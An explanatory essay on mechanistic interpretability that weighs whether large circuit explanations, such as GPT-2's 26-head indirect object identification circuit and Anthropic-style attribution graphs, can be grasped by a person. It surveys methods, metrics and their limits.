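# Can a neural circuit explanation be too large to understand?

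## What is a circuit explanation, and why might its size matter?

A circuit explanation describes how a neural network produces one particular behaviour. It lists the internal parts responsible, the connections between them, and what each part contributes. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inside of trained networks. The field exists because nobody writes the inside of a network by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

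Some circuit explanations fit in a paragraph. Others have hundreds of parts, and a person with the full list may not understand the network any better than before.

### What a transformer computes

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and computes a score for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model generates a paragraph by repeating this computation once per token.

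The computation starts by turning each token into a vector, which is just a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running total. Let $h_0$ stand for the starting vectors, $a_k$ for what the attention heads in layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ for what the neurons in layer $k$ add. Leaving out a rescaling step, the state after $\ell$ layers is

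$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can take out one term and see what changes. (The terms are not independent, though. Each layer takes the running total as its input, so removing an early term also alters the later ones.)

An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position it computes three small vectors: a query, a key and a value. When the query at one position matches the key at an earlier position, the head copies the earlier position's value to the later one. A layer contains many heads, which run in parallel.

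A neuron works at only one position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at that position and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its activation by a second set of weights and adds the products back into the stream.

### Neurons and features

Explaining a network neuron by neuron is the obvious approach, and it works better for some neurons than for others. In *Zoom In*, the essay that launched research on circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. Some of its neurons respond to curves at one particular angle, and a car neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. But another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that all of these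 share and found none.

A neuron with several unrelated meanings is polysemantic. Attention heads are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Polysemanticity affects the size of a circuit explanation because meanings multiply along connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, Olah and colleagues count the single connection between them as 25.

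The most common explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is superposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe this as the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. This is geometrically possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions, though the things they represent will interfere with each other somewhat. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis in large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more than enough neurons to represent each thing separately.

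Many researchers have moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that tends to stand for something nameable. The pattern is usually a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. "Feature" can also mean the thing the pattern stands for, such as a curve in a picture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn against confusing the two meanings. Only the pattern of activity can be part of a network. Some patterns may not have a name. Bereska and Gavves expect that some of what networks represent will match no human concept.

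Building an explanation from features instead of neurons makes each part easier to label, but it also gives the explanation far more parts to draw on. Barez and colleagues describe methods that extract millions of features.

### A circuit small enough to read

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Components here can be attention heads, neurons or features; *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that the field has not settled which of them to count. A circuit can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. The graph shows only which components are connected. A circuit explanation also describes what the components do and how they combine.

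Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, supply an example with three components. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the connection weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. In Python a string of text may open with a single or a double quotation mark, and it has to close with the same one. Their model does this with two neurons in its earliest layer and one attention head further up:

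- The quote detector is a neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark, single or double.
- The quote-type neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
- The attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote-type neuron as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query therefore matches the position of the opening mark, and the head copies the type of mark from there. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, a negative value that of a single one.

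Gao and colleagues also count the circuit at a finer grain, with a separate node for each place where a component takes a number from the stream or adds one to it. At that grain, the same circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A circuit's size depends on what one counts, so a node count means little unless one knows the grain.

Researchers test the explanation by changing some activity inside the network and watching the output. Gao and colleagues first froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation. The model still closed strings correctly, so the circuit is sufficient for the task. Then they froze the circuit's own nodes and left everything else running. Performance collapsed, so the circuit is also necessary.

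A different intervention, activation patching, replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. For example, we could give the model a string that opens with a double quote, but set the quote-type neuron to the value it takes on a single quote. If the explanation is right, the model should close the string with a single quote. If it still chose a double quote, the explanation would be wrong about that neuron. Gao and colleagues used patching to check their verbal descriptions of the nodes.

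A circuit could pass a freezing test and fail a patching test, or the reverse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore defines a circuit as a set of internal variables sufficient for a behaviour "under specified interventions".

The string circuit is close to a best case. Gao and colleagues designed the network to have small circuits, and they chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because those seemed simple. Each still took about a day of a researcher's work. When they pruned ordinary networks of comparable quality down to the parts needed for the same tasks, the circuits were about 16 times larger.

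### Checking, grasping and consulting

A person can do at least three things with an explanation like this one.

She can check it step by step, asking whether the quote detector is active on both kinds of mark and whether the head uses it as a key. To answer each question, she only has to consider one step.

She can grasp it as a whole, which means seeing how three steps together make the closing mark match: finding the opening mark, registering its type and copying the type forward.

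A reader can also consult the explanation to answer a specific question. Suppose she wants to know what would happen without the quote-type neuron. She finds that node, follows its edge to the attention head, and concludes that the head would still locate the opening quotation mark but would have no type to copy.

With three components there is hardly any difference between these. Anyone who has checked the string circuit has more or less grasped it. With a thousand edges they come apart. A person could check every edge, forgetting each as she moves to the next, and finish with good evidence that no step is wrong and no idea why the whole thing works. (Philosophers of mathematics have worried about proofs in these terms, and call a proof surveyable when a person can take it in.)

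A circuit explanation can grow even larger and still be useful to consult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses a map of Midtown Manhattan to distinguish the vehicle of understanding, which is the map, from its object, which is the layout of the streets. A good map helps someone grasp that layout, but a visitor can also use it to find and walk one route without being able to sketch the neighbourhood afterwards. Similarly, a researcher might look up one part of a very large circuit while understanding little of the whole.

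### Knowing that and understanding why

A person can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to illustrate that understanding is usually harder to get than knowledge, and that it involves connections, whereas a piece of knowledge can stand alone. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm asks what a person gains when she goes from knowing that the coffee spilled to understanding why. One prominent answer, with roots in Aristotle, is knowledge of the cause.

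Someone who tries a hundred strings on the model learns that it closes quotation marks correctly. If an expert then tells her that a certain attention head is responsible, she knows something about the cause, but she still can't say how that head's activity leads to the right mark. She has to grasp that connection to understand why the model succeeds.

A second circuit from Gao and colleagues suggests that understanding how a model works can help people predict its mistakes. The circuit comes from a different model, which must close a Python list with two brackets if it is nested inside another list and one if it is not. The circuit contains a signal for open brackets. One attention head averages this signal over all the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so anyone who understands the circuit can predict that the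 model will fail on long nested lists. The full, unpruned network did fail on them. Someone who knew only that the model closes nested lists would have no reason to expect this failure.

### The argument from size

The worry about large circuits can now take the form of an argument:

1. Understanding why a network behaves as it does requires grasping the explanation of that behaviour.
2. A person can grasp only so much at once.
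3. Some circuit explanations exceed that limit.
4. So nobody understands the behaviour by means of those explanations.

The argument's conclusion might hold even if a circuit were correct in every edge and useful to an engineer who wants to edit the network.

Each premise has some support and some opposition. Definitions of understanding as an ability count against premise 1. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* likewise treats understanding as an ability, which people show by correctly inferring what would happen if things were different. Premise 1 is false if a person can have such an ability by consulting an explanation she has never grasped.

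The philosophers Carter and Gordon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give some support for premise 2. They say that wider subjects tend to demand more of the mind because there are more propositions to believe and more relations among them to grasp. This makes large explanations harder to understand, but it doesn't show that there is a limit to what a person can understand. Premise 2 is false if training and good notation can extend what a person can grasp indefinitely.

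Premise 3 seems true if we only count a circuit's nodes. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), a circuit for a simple "greater than" task in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, keeps 895 of the 3,072 neurons in the first layer alone. But an explanation can be much shorter than a list of the circuit's nodes if many of them do the same job. Premise 3 is false if every large circuit explanation can be reduced, without losing anything it needs, to something a person can grasp.

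The conclusion, step 4, can also be false even if all three premises are true, because premise 2 includes the words "at once" and premise 1 does not. It is false if one person can grasp an explanation in stages, or if several people can grasp it together.

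## What does the indirect object identification circuit contain, and what does its short summary leave out?

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences about two people. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

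Wang and colleagues give a three-step algorithm for the task and claim that their circuit implements it:

1. Find every name so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The short summary is easy to grasp at a glance, but the circuit itself has 26 attention heads. That was large for 2022, when Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. Researchers have used the task ever since. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes it as the most replicated task in the field and checks six search algorithms against Wang and colleagues' list of heads.

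### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven classes. Five of these classes carry the information that picks out "Mary":

1. Two **previous token heads** act at "went", the word after the first "John". They copy information about "John" into the stream at that position.
2. Three **duplicate token heads** act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream.
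3. Four **induction heads** also act at the second "John". They attend to "went", because the previous token heads have left information about "John" there. Their output likewise signals that the name has occurred before, and where.
4. Four **S-inhibition heads** act at the final word, "to". (S stands for the subject, John.) They attend to the second "John", pick up what the earlier heads wrote there, and write it into the queries of the name mover heads.
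5. Three **name mover heads** also act at "to". They attend to names earlier in the sentence and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads have turned their attention away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

The three steps leave out the other two classes. Two **negative name mover heads** attend to a name and lower its score. Eight **backup name mover heads** contribute little to the answer until someone disables the name movers.

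The labels make the heads' roles look neater than they are. Wang and colleagues call one duplicate token head and two induction heads "fuzzy" because their attention spreads to other words. Induction heads were already known for a different job, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how they come to act as pointers here. The reported number of heads has also changed, and the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR conference website gives the number as 28.

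### How path patching finds a head

Activation patching alone could not have produced this list. It replaces a head's activity, and the change reaches the output both directly and through every later head that reads the altered stream. A large effect doesn't show whether the head itself raises the score of "Mary" or only feeds another head that does. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's influence along one route and holds the other routes fixed.

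Path patching needs a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which is either the final output or the query, key or value of a later head. It also needs a second sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its activity from the three-name sentence, freeze every other head at its original activity, and let the neurons recompute. Store what now arrives at the receiver.
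3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the stored value. Measure how much the score gap changes, meaning the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct paths from individual heads to the output. Patching three late heads, the name movers, sharply reduced the logit gap between the two names, while patching two others, the negative name movers, widened it. They then patched paths to the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. They traced the S-inhibition heads' values to duplicate token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys to previous token heads.

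A large effect shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers ran further experiments on each class of heads. For the name movers, they simulated a head attending only to one name and checked whether that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

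### Three criteria, and one failure

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the finished circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the average score gap of the whole model $M$, which is 3.56. Let $F(C)$ be the gap when the circuit $C$ runs normally and every other head is frozen at its average activity on three-name sentences.

**Faithfulness** requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's score gap.

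The faithfulness criterion is easier to meet than it looks, because half of the circuit's heads are enough to meet it. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, and its faithfulness score was 0.1 (lower is better).

**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for the same job, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if a researcher disables that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model carries on. So for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the quantity

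$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ disabled".

The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The circuit did well when they disabled random sets or whole classes of heads, but the 13-head circuit failed these tests. They then ran a greedy search, which builds $K$ by repeatedly adding the head that makes the discrepancy largest. This found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire score gap. The 13-head circuit did about equally badly under this search.

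So the model can do the task in ways that the 26 heads do not cover. The sets of heads that expose this gap reveal little about what is missing, because they mix heads of different classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

**Minimality** requires every head to earn its place. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that disabling $v$ on top of $K$ makes a real difference:

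$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

All 26 heads passed, the weakest with an effect of about 1% of the model's score gap. But the researcher chooses $K$. For the backup heads, Wang and colleagues chose sets that included the name movers, so the backup heads count as necessary only in a circuit that has already lost its main parts.

### What the three steps leave out

Step 2 gets the result right and the method partly wrong. It describes dropping a name, but the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in activity from altered sentences, in which one signal was correct and the other was reversed or random. They found that the score gap was roughly

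$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is the same for the name signal, with 0 for a random name. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. The model's main trick is to direct attention away from a place in the sentence.

The three steps also omit the negative heads, which work against the right answer. Disabling both raises the circuit's score gap from about 3.1 to 4.07, higher than the full model's. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training penalty when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later tested what drives the negative heads by replacing their input from the name movers with activity from a three-name sentence. The heads stopped favouring "Mary" and attended to both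 names about equally. The negative heads therefore respond to the name movers' output and suppress it.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for name movers they had missed. They disabled all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the score gap fell by only 5%. Other heads were now doing the name movers' job. The negative heads were also reducing the gap less than before, and one had begun to increase it.

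The backup heads are a loosely defined class. Wang and colleagues took the eight heads with the largest effects among those not already in another class, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two each attend mainly to one of the two occurrences of "John".

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and its cause is still in dispute. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair for one of the name movers grew as the model received extra training on the task. The paper hypothesizes that this happened because the number of backup heads grew.

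A more recent account denies that anything switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed a component's signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They write the strength of the signal as $\lambda$, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is fully reversed. A spare part that waits for a failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal got weak enough, and then jump into action. Ahmad and colleagues instead found straight lines. The contribution of a later component $r$ was

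$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

with a fixed slope $\gamma_r$. A negative slope means that the component opposes the signal all the time, including in the undamaged model, and opposes it less as it weakens. Deleting the signal lifts that opposition, which looks like a repair.

Seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit fit the law, all with negative slopes. If they are right, those heads operate in every sentence, so "backup" is a misleading name for them. But the other three heads did not fit, and most of the evidence comes from a different task, in which larger models judge statements true or false.

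The three steps and the 26-head circuit both leave out the model's neurons. Wang and colleagues left all the neurons running in their tests. Disabling any single layer of neurons after the first did little harm, but disabling every layer after the first lowered the score gap to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The neurons therefore do something essential that the circuit explanation does not cover.

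### The size depends on the unit

The circuit contains 26 heads, which is 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. But each head in the circuit acts at a particular position in the sentence, and Wang and colleagues report that the circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of head and position.

Counting connections gives a much larger number. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) redrew the circuit as a graph with 1,041 edges. They separated each head's query, key and value, and added each layer's neurons as a single node. Many of these edges come from a drawing convention. Where Wang and colleagues drew one arrow between two classes, Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one class to every member of the other.

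They also built ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. It starts at the output and works back, deleting each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. With a high threshold, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, which were all on Wang and colleagues' list and were together sufficient for the task. With a lower threshold, it returned a circuit with 443 edges that included the negative heads, along with many heads that nobody had documented. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for this task, but neither of these runs supports that description.

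Even at a fixed standard of quality, the circuit's size depends on the search method. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran two newer search methods on the task and compared the smallest circuit from each that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. One method's circuit had 6,498 edges, and the other's had between 256 and 268.

| Explanation of the same task | Unit | Size |
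|---|---|---|
| Summary by Wang and colleagues | steps | 3 |
| Their circuit | classes of heads | 7 |
| Their circuit | attention heads | 26 of 144 |
| Their circuit, redrawn by Conmy and colleagues | edges | 1,041 of 32,923 |
| ACDC, lower threshold | edges | 443 of 32,923 |
| EAP-IG, run by Zhang and colleagues | edges | 6,498 |
| Edge Pruning, run by Zhang and colleagues | edges | 256 to 268 |

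All of these graphs treat each layer of neurons as one node. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so splitting those nodes into neurons could add as many as 36,864 components.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) measures the mechanism by how many dimensions of the residual stream it occupies, a unit that cuts across components. In GPT-2 small, removing 13 dimensions at the second occurrence of the subject's name was enough to bring the choice between the two names close to chance. In Gemma-2, a larger model from Google, it took 448 dimensions.

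### How the score shifts with the test

The figure of 87% depends on choices that look like details. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept Wang and colleagues' circuit as it was and varied the test:

- Disabling the edges outside the circuit, instead of the heads outside it, raised the score substantially. With the circuit's token positions kept, the median went well above 100%, which means that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model does.
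- Replacing activity with that from a single three-name sentence, instead of an average over many, lowered the score.
- Ignoring token positions also lowered it.
- Working out the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first, as Wang and colleagues had done.

The first of these is the most awkward, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions. Miller and colleagues think that version of the test best matches the original hypothesis.

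The scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore come from overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others.

Miller and colleagues argue that the test partly defines the task, and they don't single out one test as correct. Setting the rest of the model to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes must supply this too. Setting the rest to its average on similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the circuit had to do. They also warn against grading search algorithms by their overlap with an earlier circuit found with a different kind of test.

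### Other sentences

If the three-step algorithm is right, the model should struggle with sentences in which both names repeat. If we insert "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives her something, step 2 drops both names and step 3 has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra "John" instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%. The explanation therefore helped them find a real weakness, although they concede that someone could have found these sentences without it.

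The model still got about 77% of these sentences right, and the three steps do not explain how. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the original circuit, run alone, did better on such sentences than the full model. In the circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the duplicate token heads, so the circuit does not detect the repetition of "Mary", which interferes with the full model's answer.

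Adding 10 edges for the second "Mary" made the circuit behave like the model again, and a third "Mary" required another 10. The new circuits reused all the old components, which is good evidence that the heads perform stable functions beyond the sentences Wang and colleagues studied. But the list of edges gets longer as the explanation covers more kinds of sentence.

### The model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues compared the 26-head circuit's choice of name with the model's on each of a set of ordinary sentences. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On most of the other sentences that the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right answer.

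GPT-2 small fails on fewer than 1% of these sentences, so a circuit can miss nearly all the failures and still have an excellent average. Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit did worse on the model's mistakes than on correct answers that were equally close, so the difference can't be explained just by how easily a small disturbance flips a close call.

They then searched for the missing parts among 3,574 possible additions to the 26 heads, each a head at a particular position, and selected 63. On new sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Adding 63 at random did less well, and so did a simple bias towards the wrong name, so the selected heads seem to carry information about particular mistakes.

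The list of heads is short because it is meant to explain only how GPT-2 small succeeds at this task, which takes 26 heads or perhaps 13. Explaining most of the model's failures as well takes dozens more parts, which nobody has yet sorted into named classes.

### Different circuits for the same task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* tested whether this circuit is the only one for the task, using a search that penalised reusing edges from a circuit it had already found. The search produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Each got every test sentence right with all other edges set to zero. After 20 such runs, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

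They also found a three-edge circuit that gets 86.7% of the sentences right. It runs from the input to the first layer of neurons, from there to the value of a single late attention head, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues classed this head as one of two negative name movers.

A head can solve the task by itself even though it lowers the score of the right answer, probably because this circuit gives it no information for its query or key, so it attends evenly to every word. It would then lower each name's score once per occurrence, twice for "John" and once for "Mary", leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the three-edge circuit uses a different algorithm from the three steps, and an even shorter one.

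*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which become active only after a failure. The evidence that they are active together is indirect, because each circuit ran with everything outside it set to zero, which never happens in normal use. The experiment shows that many subsets of the network can do the task, but not that the network uses them all at once.

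Small networks allow a more thorough search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and tested every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They point out that having many such circuits may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since several explanations could serve equally well. It matters more to someone who wants an explanation to give a sense of understanding.

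How much the circuits differ also depends on the standard used in the search. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports runs of Edge Pruning under two standards. When a circuit only had to pick the right name, the runs shared 35 of the 644 edges that appeared in any of them. When it had to match the model's scores for every possible next token, they shared 226 of 787. The stricter standard made the circuits more alike and also larger, averaging about 499 edges instead of 320.

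## How large is an attribution graph, and how much of it does anyone read?

The 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found explain how a model handles a whole family of sentences. An attribution graph explains only the choice of one token on one prompt, yet it usually has many more parts. This is mostly because an attention head counts as one component however much it does, while an attribution graph has a separate node for every feature at every position where that feature is active.

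Researchers at Anthropic developed the method, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains it using a small 18-layer research model and a fictional organisation. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model finishes the acronym with "DAG". The published explanation is a diagram with a handful of boxes, but the graphs behind such diagrams can have millions of edges.

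### Replacing neurons with features

Neurons are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neurons' output using features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, as a neuron would, but it can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises the transcoder for getting the neurons' output wrong and for having many features active at once.

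The second penalty lets a transcoder have millions of features but use very few at a time. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, has 30 million, of which 235 are active on an average token.

The imitation is imperfect. When the transcoder took over from the neurons entirely, the research model's top choice of next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. To study one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features got wrong, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The output then matches exactly. (The graph explains neither the error nodes nor the copied attention patterns, which makes it useless on some prompts.)

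Letting features write to many layers also makes the graphs simpler. In the graph of one example prompt, the average path from input to output has 2.3 edges, compared with 3.7 when each layer has its own transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer graph contains a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merges. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the model really does this, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

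### How the edges reach the millions

An attribution graph has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. To take invented numbers, suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature that promotes the letter D has a strength of 0.5. The edge between them then has a weight of 2.

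With the attention patterns fixed and the transcoder standing in for the neurons, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The total input to a feature is therefore just the sum of the edges that arrive at it:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

This lets a researcher say exactly what share of a feature's input came from each source, but very many sources have a share. A feature can have an edge to almost any feature in a later layer, at the same position or a later one, so the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the number of possible edges. Ten tokens of text at Haiku's average of 235 features per token give 2,350 features, which form about 2.8 million pairs.

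*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces edges only for the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in computer memory.

### Pruning

Most of the nodes and edges have very little effect on the output, so Ameisen and colleagues delete them. Their algorithm has to count indirect effects as well as direct ones, since a feature can matter only by way of other features. It works as follows:

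1. Ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $N$.
2. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. $N$ holds the one-step paths, $N^2$ the two-step paths, and so on, so the total is $B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$.
3. Use $B$ to rank the nodes by their influence on the output. Keep nodes from the top of the ranking until they account for 80% of all influence.
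4. Rank the edges between the surviving nodes in a similar way, and keep enough of them to account for 98%.

Ameisen and colleagues call the two percentages arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph manageable. These settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

The result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues, who build these graphs, describe this as "too much information to interpret all at once", which comes close to directly stating premise 3 in the argument from size.

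### What each extra node adds

A researcher can prune harder and get a smaller graph, but it will explain less. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes the graph explains. Error nodes count as unexplained, and so do any nodes that pruning has removed. (Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion is a different measure.)

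They pruned the graph for another acronym prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group", at four settings. The last column below shows the rise in the score per node added since the row above.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

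Each node in the last batch adds about a tenth as much to the score as a node in the first batch after the first 27 nodes. A reader who has worked through the default graph of 55 nodes has to read 181 more, over three times as many, to raise the score from 0.70 to 0.87.

The effort per node probably goes up as well, because a new node can connect to any existing node. The maximum number of edges is 1,485 for a graph of 55 nodes and 27,730 for one of 236.

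So a reader with limited capacity should start with the most influential nodes and stop fairly early. This supports the idea that large explanations have a small core but doesn't establish it, because the table covers only one easy prompt. The algorithm also keeps the most influential nodes first, so later nodes were always likely to add less, and only the speed of the decline is a finding about the model.

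The score also measures how much input a graph accounts for, and a node can account for a lot of input without being informative. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that a large fraction of the active features and edges on a prompt are usually "boring". In an addition problem, for example, many features just represent that the text is about numbers. These features are essential to the output, but they don't explain how the model picks the right number. A node with little influence on a typical answer, meanwhile, might be the one that explains a mistake. In the indirect object identification circuit, a short list of heads covered the model's successes but missed most of its failures.

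### Boxes drawn by hand

Before turning a pruned graph into a diagram, a researcher has to label its features. She looks at text that activates each feature, the tokens it promotes, and the features it connects to. Features near the input usually respond to particular words, and features near the output usually promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Those in the middle are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human labels more reliable.

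Human labels also go wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check theirs properly only in arithmetic, where they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found numerous mistakes. For instance, they had labeled a feature "the answer ends in 5" when it was really for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect labels to be worse in areas such as refusals of harmful requests, where nobody can plot every case.

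The next step is to group features into supernodes, which become the boxes of the diagram. In the acronym graph, three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to that word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues put them in one box because only the word's initial D matters for the acronym and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

They group features by hand, and depending on the claim they want to make, they group those that are active in similar contexts or those that have similar effects or connections. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed, and they concede that the process is "inherently somewhat subjective". Researchers have since worked on automating it, as in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026)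 still relies on human experts to get from the graph to the final circuit.

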